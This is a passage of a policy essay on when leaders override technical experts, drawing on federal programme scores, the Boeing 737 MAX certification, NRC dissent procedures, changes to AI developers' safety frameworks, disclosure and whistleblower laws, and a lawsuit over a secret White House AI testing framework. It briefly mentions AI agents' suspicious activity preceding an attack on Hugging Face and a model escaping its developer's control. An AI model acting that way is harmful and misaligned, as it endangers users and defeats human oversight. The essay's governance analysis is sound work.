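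Economic forecasting offers a clearer test, because forecasts can later be checked against what happened. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) summarises research comparing two American agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which works closely with the president, was systematically more optimistic in some longer-range forecasts than the less political Social Security Administration. This fits the idea that staff who work close to a leader skew their forecasts. But neither agency's optimism changed over time in line with its number of political staff, which it should have done if political appointments caused the skew.

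### Do political managers run worse programmes?

Lewis's own study, the best-known comparison of American programmes under political and career managers, used scores that the George W. Bush administration gave to 614 federal programmes. Agencies and budget examiners together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Each programme received a score out of 100 based on the answers, with results counting for half. Lewis then identified who ran the bureau responsible for each programme.

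| | Career managers | Appointees not confirmed by the Senate | Appointees confirmed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Average time in the post | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |

Appointees tend to run larger and more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage. Lewis still found that programmes run by appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower after adjusting for budget, programme type and the politics when the programme was created. A gain of that size would move a programme from about the 90th percentile to the 95th. The administration was grading its own appointees, so any favouritism probably reduced the measured gap.

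Career managers were more likely to have worked in the same bureau before and had been in charge longer, and both were associated with better scores. Earlier work in the bureau was associated with 4 to 5 more points, and each extra ten months in charge with 2 to 2.5 more, up to about eight years. Appointees' advantages, such as business experience, were not associated with higher overall scores. Bureau chiefs with fixed terms, who are harder to dismiss, scored 11 to 12 points higher than others.

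Gallo and Lewis (2010), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the work to 1,016 programmes. They found that programmes run by managers from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career officials. How a leader chooses appointees therefore seems to matter, as well as their number.

Lewis's evidence has weaknesses. The difference disappeared in his full analysis when he replaced the scores with the administration's broad grades, such as "effective" and "adequate", which he thought were less informative and easier to manipulate. Presidents also had not assigned programmes to managers at random, so appointees may simply have received the hardest jobs. His statistical checks found no sign of this, but such checks can miss things.

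Lewis's scores measure management, and a well-managed testing programme could still produce a wrong result. He also didn't look at whether the appointees had overruled anyone. The value of continuity is the lesson that applies most readily to AI. CAISI had two directors and an acting head between April and July 2026, and a new head of a testing centre needs time to learn which measurements to trust. That turnover shouldn't be converted into points on Lewis's scale, because the bureaus he studied ran grants, regulations and benefits. He found that research programmes scored highest, and suggested that politicians have more trouble interfering with work they don't understand. AI testing is technical enough to benefit from this, but it is now so prominent that the protection is unreliable.

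### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examined how Boeing designed the aircraft and how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved it. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, so its judgements of blame come from one party, but they drew on company records and testimony from FAA employees.

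House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that several career officials had documented examples, which the investigators thought matched a draft survey of the FAA's safety culture. In Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators say that some of the designs managers accepted appeared to break FAA rules or guidance.

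Two FAA cases stand out as overrides in the strict sense. On the MAX, specialists worried that fragments from a disintegrating engine could cut the cables that control the rudder, and they wanted more protection. Managers accepted Boeing's argument that the existing design was good enough. On Boeing's 787, specialists objected when the company removed some of the wing's lightning protection, and managers again sided with Boeing.

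Neither decision caused the crashes. The crashes began with MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly if a single sensor was faulty. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the investigators concluded that the company withheld crucial information about it from the FAA. This included a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Nobody had properly described the danger to the FAA's specialists, so they could not give a warning for managers to overrule.

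The FAA came closer to an override after the first crash. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying and relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. Whether to accept that risk for a few months was partly a value judgement that leaders are entitled to make, but they were far too confident that pilots could cope.

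Unlike Lewis's averages, an investigation like this can show what happened inside one organisation. But Congress investigated because two aircraft had crashed, so the case can't show how often FAA managers overruled specialists without causing harm, or prevented harm by doing so. Investigators have not traced an accident to the rudder cables or the lightning protection. The managers may have been right, or the accidents the specialists feared may be rare.

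AI evaluators outside a company, like aviation regulators, depend on the developer for information and see what it chooses to show them. In other respects, aviation regulators were in a much stronger position. The FAA had binding rules, decades of accident records and the legal power to refuse approval, so its specialists could point to the requirement they thought a manager had ignored. Congress later changed the certification law. An AI evaluator can usually appeal only to a threshold the company set for itself, and often has to argue about what that threshold means.

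### Ratings of AI safety frameworks

Several organisations grade AI developers' safety policies, and changes in those grades may indicate whether revisions make standards worse. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, lowered its score for Anthropic's RSP from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 rewrite, which moved the company from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced some precise commitments and thresholds with more qualitative ones, which made it harder for outsiders to check whether the company had kept its commitments.

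The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers on a broader set of questions. OpenAI got a D+ in December 2024, a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December 2025. During that period, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor did. Its overall grade still rose because the grade covered much more than the framework, including transparency and whistleblower policies. The institute also changed its questions between editions, which may explain part of any change in grade.

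SaferAI's comparison is more useful for judging a revision because SaferAI scored two versions of the same document, but it still measures only the text. A developer's score would fall after the kind of honest retreat that GovAI's researchers preferred to an empty promise, even if the danger stayed the same or fell. A developer can also become more cautious without its score changing, as OpenAI did when it halted some of its training in the summer of 2026 under the same framework it had used since April 2025.

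The danger also depends on what the company has built. A developer with a weak framework and a less capable model may pose less risk than a competitor with a strong framework and a model that can hack into banks. A lower rating is a fair reason to ask why the company removed a safeguard and what replaced it, but it can't show that leaders overrode the technical staff, who may have asked for the change themselves.

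### When outsiders were right

Outsiders have sometimes corrected experts' mistakes. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists argued that American drug regulators and trial designers were too cautious. Patients who would probably die before a trial ended could not get experimental drugs, and some trials excluded people for taking medicines that were keeping them alive. Activists learned the science, won seats on committees and helped persuade officials to widen access. *Impure Science* (1996), Steven Epstein's history of the movement, describes how researchers came to accept many of the activists' criticisms, and how some activists later began asking for slower and more rigorous tests after a large trial found that early treatment with the drug AZT did not prolong life.

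Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization told the public that the virus was not airborne. In July 2020, a group of 239 scientists, many of them specialists in how particles move through air, publicly urged health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, and most eventually did. Infectious disease experts had relied on old assumptions about droplets that physicists and engineers were better able to judge.

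In both cases, the outsiders succeeded by bringing evidence or arguments that the experts had missed. Officials who changed course had new technical reasons, so these were not overrides. The cases support including a wider range of people in technical decisions, but not letting a leader ignore the technical conclusions.

Some real overrides also look wise in retrospect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the heads of the American armed forces recommended air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. American planners did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invading army. Kennedy had no better intelligence than his generals, but he was more worried about what would happen if their plan went wrong. His decision was a judgement about how much risk was acceptable,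 and the generals' expertise gave them no special claim to make that judgement.

Lewis also found some advantages for political experience. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House ran programmes that scored 13 to 14 points higher on the clarity and design of their purpose, but not on planning, management or results. He also cites research on American states' revenue forecasts, which were most accurate when a political appointee led career staff or a career director led staff who could be dismissed at will. Leaders and staff may have corrected each other's biases, which is a reason for leaders to keep questioning their experts. The forecasters also learned within a year or so how wrong they had been, and few people who judge the dangers of an AI model get that kind of correction.

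Technical staff can also be too permissive. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop its agents' suspicious activity. An executive who had overruled them and kept the cyber evaluations closed might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face the following month.

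## How changes and disagreements are recorded

Few organisations publish a record of when a leader overruled a finding. This is partly why researchers who study political control have to rely on surveys and programme scores, and it also makes most of the AI cases hard to classify.

### What a record needs

To tell a reasoned revision from an override, an outsider needs to know the old and new text, who proposed the change, who approved it, what the technical staff recommended, the evidence, the reason, any dissent, when the change took effect, and when it is due for review.

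Suppose a developer raises its threshold for help with biological weapons from doubling a novice's chance of success to tripling it. It publishes the old and new texts and the date, and briefly explains that the old threshold caught models posing little real danger. Its evaluators may have asked for the change after a larger trial. Or they may have opposed it, with the trial still running and the chief executive wanting to launch within the month. The published record would be the same in either case unless it included the evaluators' recommendation and the evidence.

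The other fields help with smaller questions. Readers need to know who proposed a change because they have more reason to be suspicious of one from the product team than one from the evaluators. They need the approver's name to know whom to hold responsible. Dissent needs its own entry because a team can recommend something by a narrow majority, and a leader who sides with the minority is still following some of the experts. The review date matters most for emergency measures, which can easily become permanent if nobody has to review them.

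### What AI developers must publish

California's SB 53 applies its rules on frameworks to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, such a company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

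California's SB 53 doesn't specify what a justification must contain, and the developer initially decides which changes are material. The developer has 30 days after a change to publish its justification, so the public may learn of the change late. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, when SB 53 was not yet law. Under SB 53, a developer could apparently make a similar change, launch eight days later, and publish its justification as late as 22 days after the launch.

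The European rules are stricter about records but give the public less information. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must attach a change log to every update of their framework, with a version number, the date, and how and why they changed it. They must give the Commission's AI Office access to the update within five business days, and reassess the framework at least once a year. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

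New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators replaced much of the original bill with text similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers must update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

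Developers that ignore these American laws risk fairly small fines, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation in California. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's framework rules cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

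A developer can also keep the document that satisfies the law separate from the one its leaders use to make decisions. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. If its leaders rewrote the Preparedness Framework, the law might therefore require OpenAI to justify the change only if the Frontier Governance Framework changed too. Anthropic also cites a separate Frontier Compliance Framework among the documents it uses to comply with such laws, so its RSP change log may go further than any law requires.

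The two OpenAI documents differ in what they cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the compliance document of May 2026 includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would think the company had dropped the subject. The compliance document does not mention that persuasion was once a reason to delay a launch.

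In the compliance document, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group inform this justification. The record would be useful internally, especially if a model later caused harm, but the promise does not cover publishing it or noting where leadership disagreed with the group.

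None of these rules on framework changes requires a developer to publish what its technical staff recommended or whether anyone dissented. Developers that keep voluntary change logs usually leave this out too, as Anthropic did for its May 2025 amendment.

### The White House's changes to regulations

American agencies have worked under a more demanding rule since 1993, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866. An agency that wants to issue a significant regulation must first send a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. After the agency publishes the regulation, it must identify, "in a complete, clear, and simple manner", the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft. It must also identify which of those changes OIRA suggested or recommended.

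The second requirement comes closer to a public record of override than anything in the AI rules. It lets a reader compare what the agency wanted with what the White House wanted. The comparison is imperfect because an agency's draft may already reflect its political leaders' wishes. The order also doesn't require anyone to say whether OIRA had new evidence or what the agency's scientists thought of the changes.

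Compliance has been poor. In January 1998, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), reported on 122 regulatory actions at four agencies and found complete public documentation of the changes for only about a quarter of them. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a citizen who finds records missing can complain but can't sue under it.

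In 2003 GAO found that OIRA applied the disclosure rules only to formal review, although OIRA officials said they could have their greatest influence during informal review, before an agency formally submits its draft. OIRA also disclosed only documents exchanged by its branch chiefs and more senior staff, although most exchanges were between more junior staff. An agency could therefore accept a White House change before submitting its draft and truthfully report that formal review had changed nothing. GAO recommended extending disclosure to informal review. In 2009 it found that agencies still did not consistently identify which changes had come from OIRA.

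### Decisions that escape the rules

Executive Order 12866 covers regulations that an agency intends to have the force of law, and the steps that lead to them. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, so the order doesn't require NIST to identify the words the White House asked it to delete from the AI Risk Management Framework. The public knows about the requested deletions because the White House chose to announce them in its Action Plan. If an official had made the same request by phone, readers of the next draft would have seen only that some words had been removed.

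A sensible reason for treating guidance more lightly is that agencies issue a great deal of it, much of it trivial, and a full review of every technical bulletin would delay public warnings about software flaws. This reason is weaker when companies have to follow the guidance under a contract or expect regulators to hold them to it.

Oral instructions are harder to trace. Federal record-keeping rules require agencies to document substantive decisions that officials make orally, so CAISI or the Commerce Department should have a written record of the instruction to stop publishing. They don't have to publish that record. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request existing documents but doesn't oblige an agency to create one, so a request would turn up nothing if nobody wrote the instruction down.

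Informal reporting can also leave changes unrecorded. If CAISI's staff show early results to a White House office and someone there expresses doubt, the staff may change the wording before a formal draft exists. Nobody has approved or rejected anything, and the final report matches the only draft on file. GAO found much the same problem with OIRA. An agency can also often withhold emails that contain advice given before a decision.

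Companies can also avoid creating a record without changing their frameworks. A duty to explain changes to a framework's text doesn't apply when an executive shortens the testing period, decides that a model doesn't need review, or removes a recommendation from a memo.

### Two records compared

The table fills in the nine fields for Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP in February 2026 and the halt to CAISI's publications that June.

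| Field | RSP version 3.0 | Halt to CAISI's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | Public: both versions | Reported by anonymous sources: the gist of the instruction |
| Proposer | Public: formally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; Holden Karnofsky has described leading the drafting | Unknown: the reports cover who gave the instruction, not whose idea it was |
| Approver | Public: the board, though not how its members voted | Reported by anonymous sources: officials including Sean Cairncross |
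| Technical recommendation | Unknown: some staff publicly supported the change | Unknown |
| Evidence | Public: a laboratory trial, experience with ambiguous tests, and a RAND report on security | Unknown |
| Reason | Public: a long explanation | Reported by anonymous sources: officials were putting the June executive order into effect |
| Dissent | Unknown inside the company | Reported by anonymous sources: some administration officials objected; CAISI's own view is unknown |
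| Effective date | Public: 24 February 2026 | Reported by anonymous sources: by the second week of June 2026 |
| Review date | Unknown: no date announced for reconsidering the change | Unknown: no public end date |

Six of the nine fields are public for Anthropic, and none are public for the halt. Critics could read Anthropic's argument about competitors before attacking it, but critics of the halt have had to guess at the reasoning behind it.

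The technical recommendation is unknown in both cases, so even Anthropic's much better record doesn't show whether leaders overrode their staff. The company could say in a sentence or two whether its evaluators and security engineers supported the change and how many did not.

In a public national-security memo from June, the White House named security officials in a section on AI threats but left out CAISI, according to Hindustan Times. This supports the view that officials wanted to move responsibility to the security agencies, but it doesn't show who decided that CAISI should stop publishing.

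### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the framework is part of a programme in which companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns and sues over what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework and related records on 7 August. Allen (2026) argues in the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access to them, without legislation or outside oversight. Companies may decline to join the programme, so "choosing" is a strong word, but Conner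 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it a de facto licensing system. In mid-October, Conner listed several things outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question had become pressing after the September request to hold new models back from UK AISI.

The group sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September, according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). The defendants are Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group wanted the unclassified material by the end of the month. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argued that some of the testing had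 to stay secret, and a spokesperson said that information being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, which summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the attached index. It reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

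| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs, naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

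The government's best case for secrecy is for withholding the messages to the labs. It says it took the names from confidential customer lists, and a hostile intelligence service would like to know which organisations have early access to a model that can find security holes. Even so, the government could probably disclose how many partners there are and how officials choose them.

Withholding the whole framework is harder to defend. The privilege for internal advice generally protects discussion before a decision, not a policy the government has adopted, although a separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. The national-security ground is stronger in court because judges usually defer to officials about what is properly classified. But an agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government claims there is no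 such part in any of the 60 pages. The seven-page framework may consist mostly of sensitive thresholds, but it probably contains at least one harmless sentence, such as one on how a company joins or leaves.

The group had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The only record the government identified on this point was the draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the final one, and it withheld that too. It identified no record setting out the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the vulnerability-reporting programme. Perhaps nobody wrote any terms down, or the search missed them. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

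### Secrecy and candour

Some secrecy is necessary. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A company that published every detail of its safeguards would also help people get round them.

Most of the nine fields don't contain that sort of detail, however. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing who approved a change, when it took effect, or whether the evaluators agreed with it. The sensitive material is usually in the evidence and sometimes in the text, both of which officials can redact. The government's index listed the framework's title, date and length but not its contents.

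New York's AI law lets developers redact their reports on new models to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the redactions and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has a similar rule and requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years. When Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers get a version with few or no redactions. By contrast, Hickok points out that the June executive order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

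The worry about candour is harder to answer. An evaluator who expects her advice to appear in the newspapers may soften it, or give it orally instead of in a memo. A record of "one dissent" on a team of three may also identify the dissenter.

The best evidence on how keeping records affects candour comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay of about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman in meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), also found more conformity, but their evidence suggested that this was outweighed by better preparation. Evaluators at an AI company can be dismissed by their employer, while central bankers have secure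 terms, so the loss of candour at the company could well be greater.

The committee announces its decision and the names of dissenting voters at once, releases minutes after three weeks, and holds back transcripts for five years. An AI developer could likewise publish the final recommendation and a short account of any dissent with its decision, while leaving out names and keeping drafts and discussions private. It could release technical evidence after fixing the weakness involved. A five-year delay would be much too long for most of this material, since by then nobody may be using the model.

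## How staff can disagree and be protected

Requiring developers to publish their evaluators' dissent achieves little if the evaluators never write it down. Staff who disagree with a leader can object formally inside the organisation, where they mainly need a reply from the person who overruled them, or take their concern to someone outside it, in which case they need protection from losing their jobs.

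### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. They can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft document, and the Differing Professional Opinions programme to object to a position the agency has already settled.

Non-concurrence is for people who helped write or review a draft, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. A reviewer who won't sign off on a document writes her objection on a form. Her supervisor comments in the next section, and management must then evaluate the concerns and give the agency's position. The NRC attaches the form to the draft as it moves up the approval chain, so whoever signs can read the objection and the answer together. Google's leaders may not have had that chance with Bard, because the assessment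 they received no longer included the recommendation against launching.

Any employee or contractor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both this procedure and the agency's non-concurrence procedure. In 2012 he refused to concur with an inspection report about earthquake faults near the plant. In July 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion, arguing that new evidence about the faults meant the plant no longer met the conditions of its licence. A panel reviewed his argument and disagreed, and the head of the responsible office accepted the panel's conclusion. Peck appealed to the agency's most senior staff official, who turned him down in September 2014.

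Peck lost, but the NRC published the case file, so anyone can read what he recommended, who rejected it and why. The public has no comparable file for any of the disputes at AI companies. But the NRC's process took about 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout.

The NRC doesn't publish every case promptly. In October 2008 an employee challenged how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue. The agency accepted the filing the same day and sent it to the responsible office ten days later. It didn't release the papers until April 2010, in response to a freedom of information request, according to the NRC's file list (2010).

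Neither procedure gives staff a veto, but they get a considered answer and can still take their concerns elsewhere. Under the NRC's directive on differing opinions, using the programme, or declining to, doesn't affect an employee's right to take safety concerns to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel (which investigates retaliation against federal employees) or Congress.

### Use, trust and delay

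NRC staff start these procedures about ten times a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Filings may be rare because supervisors settle most disagreements informally, as the agency encourages them to, or because staff stay quiet, expecting to be ignored or punished. The number of filings isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

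The NRC's inspector general audited the differing opinions programme in 2000, and a panel of senior managers and a union representative evaluated it again for the NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002). In a later review of both procedures, the NRC collected complaints from staff and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones. In a study of reprisal that the NRC published in 2018, some staff reported that speaking up had harmed their careers, even though the agency had encouraged dissent for years.

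The NRC revised both procedures in March 2026, mainly to make them faster. Non-concurrence historically took 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15 days. It cut the target for differing opinions from 135 business days, which it had often missed, to between 11 and 21. It now screens each dissent for its importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and frees the assigned staff from other work until they finish.

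Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that faster reviews would be just as thorough. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, which is an encouraging sign that reviews can be faster but very little evidence that they will be as thorough. A dispute like Peck's, over how hard an earthquake might shake a reactor, could be difficult to settle in a month.

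The pressure for speed came partly from political leaders. Congress had told the agency to keep any delay in proportion to the safety significance of the dissent, and a presidential order called for wider reform of the NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended handling dissenting opinions faster and finding ways to resolve them without escalation. So leaders can weaken a dissent procedure by revising it, just as they can a safety threshold. But this revision may help dissenters, because an answer that arrives in three weeks can still change a decision. If the managers whose decision is in dispute also screen the dissent for importance, however, they can limit the attention it gets.

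### What Congress changed in aviation

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act lets employees who work on certification at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, appeal a decision about whether a design meets the rules. The FAA must answer in writing and give its grounds. Officials who handle an appeal must disclose any private contact with the manufacturer about it.

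Specialists who wanted more protection for the MAX's rudder cables could have used such an appeal to make their managers explain why they accepted Boeing's argument. But Congress gave manufacturers the same right, so Boeing can also appeal against a specialist's finding. The FAA also had to create a confidential programme for its engineers and inspectors to report safety concerns.

Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the people who do it, bars their supervisors from interfering, and extends the industry's whistleblower protections to manufacturers' staff. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the law reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by reorganising, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Evaluators at AI companies are in a similar position,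 since their employer sets their pay, but no regulator approves their appointment or could object if a manager pressured them.

### Channels at AI companies

The channels that AI companies have published are mostly for reporting breaches of the rules. Under its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised to protect them from retaliation, and let complaints about the officer go to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. The company kept an anonymous channel when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

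OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework refers employees to the company's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy. They can use the policy to report violations of the framework or concerns about its "implementation", which could include a poor decision made within the rules. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets out no reporting channel of its own, so staff have to rely on Google's general code of conduct, which invites reports of misconduct and prohibits retaliation.

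| | NRC | Anthropic (2025 policy) | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Google DeepMind (Google's code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Staff; contractors too for differing opinions | Staff | Any employee | Google's workforce |
| What they can raise | Disagreement with a draft or a settled position | Possible breaches of the RSP | Violations of the framework, or concerns about its implementation | Possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law |
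| Who reviews it | Managers; for differing opinions, a panel and then a senior official | Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report concerns the officer | Not named in the framework | Google's own compliance staff |
| Must the objector get an answer on the merits? | Yes | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty |
| What the public sees | Some case files | No routine publication of cases | No routine publication of cases | No routine publication of cases |

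An evaluator at Anthropic who thought a release had broken the 2025 policy would normally report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who had approved the release. This makes the route to the board important, but to use it she would have to frame her complaint as being about the officer's conduct, which is much more hostile than disagreeing with a test result.

California's SB 53 has since added duties for the largest developers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these developers must let staff who handle serious risks report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must also give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, except those accused of wrongdoing in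 a report. These summaries partly restore the flow of information to directors that OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. But the monthly updates only have to describe the investigation, so the chief executive still doesn't have to explain why he thinks the evaluator is wrong.

### Who can go outside under SB 53

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that whistleblower laws protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were still legal.

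SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. Any employee of a developer covered by the law can report a legal violation to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that violations now include a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework, or to publish a justification for a material change to it. Employees can also report materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risks.

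A smaller group, called "covered employees", can report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. The definition could cover most of the security department or only a few people on the safety team, and courts may have to decide. It excludes contractors, though AI companies often use them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts included contractors and that lawmakers narrowed the protections late in the bill's passage.

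Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, the danger must also risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but not if a person directs it. An evaluator would have to estimate the scale of the possible harm before she knew whether the law protected her.

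If the company retaliates, she can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove that it would have treated her the same way anyway. This burden of proof matters because employers nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections. She rejects the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

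The state can also fine an employer, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. And a report may not lead to any action. Employees can report catastrophic risks to California's attorney general, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken the law.

### Europe and the bills in Congress

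From 2 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects relatives who could face retaliation at work, which the Institute for Law & AI considers important in places where both members of a couple often work in AI.

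For someone who has been overruled, the most useful part of the EU whistleblower directive is its definition of a breach, which includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as well as illegal ones. If a leader split a risky release into several small ones so that none triggered a review, an employee could argue that this defeated the purpose of the AI Act even if each step followed its wording. The employee would still have to connect the act to an EU rule. The directive also does little for Google DeepMind's staff in London, because Britain has left the EU. British law is older and in one respect more generous, since it protects workers who reasonably believe that their report reveals a likely danger to anyone's health or safety and is in the public interest.

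U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

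| | SB 53 | European directive | Senate bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | All employees for legal violations; covered employees for catastrophic risks | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and some relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
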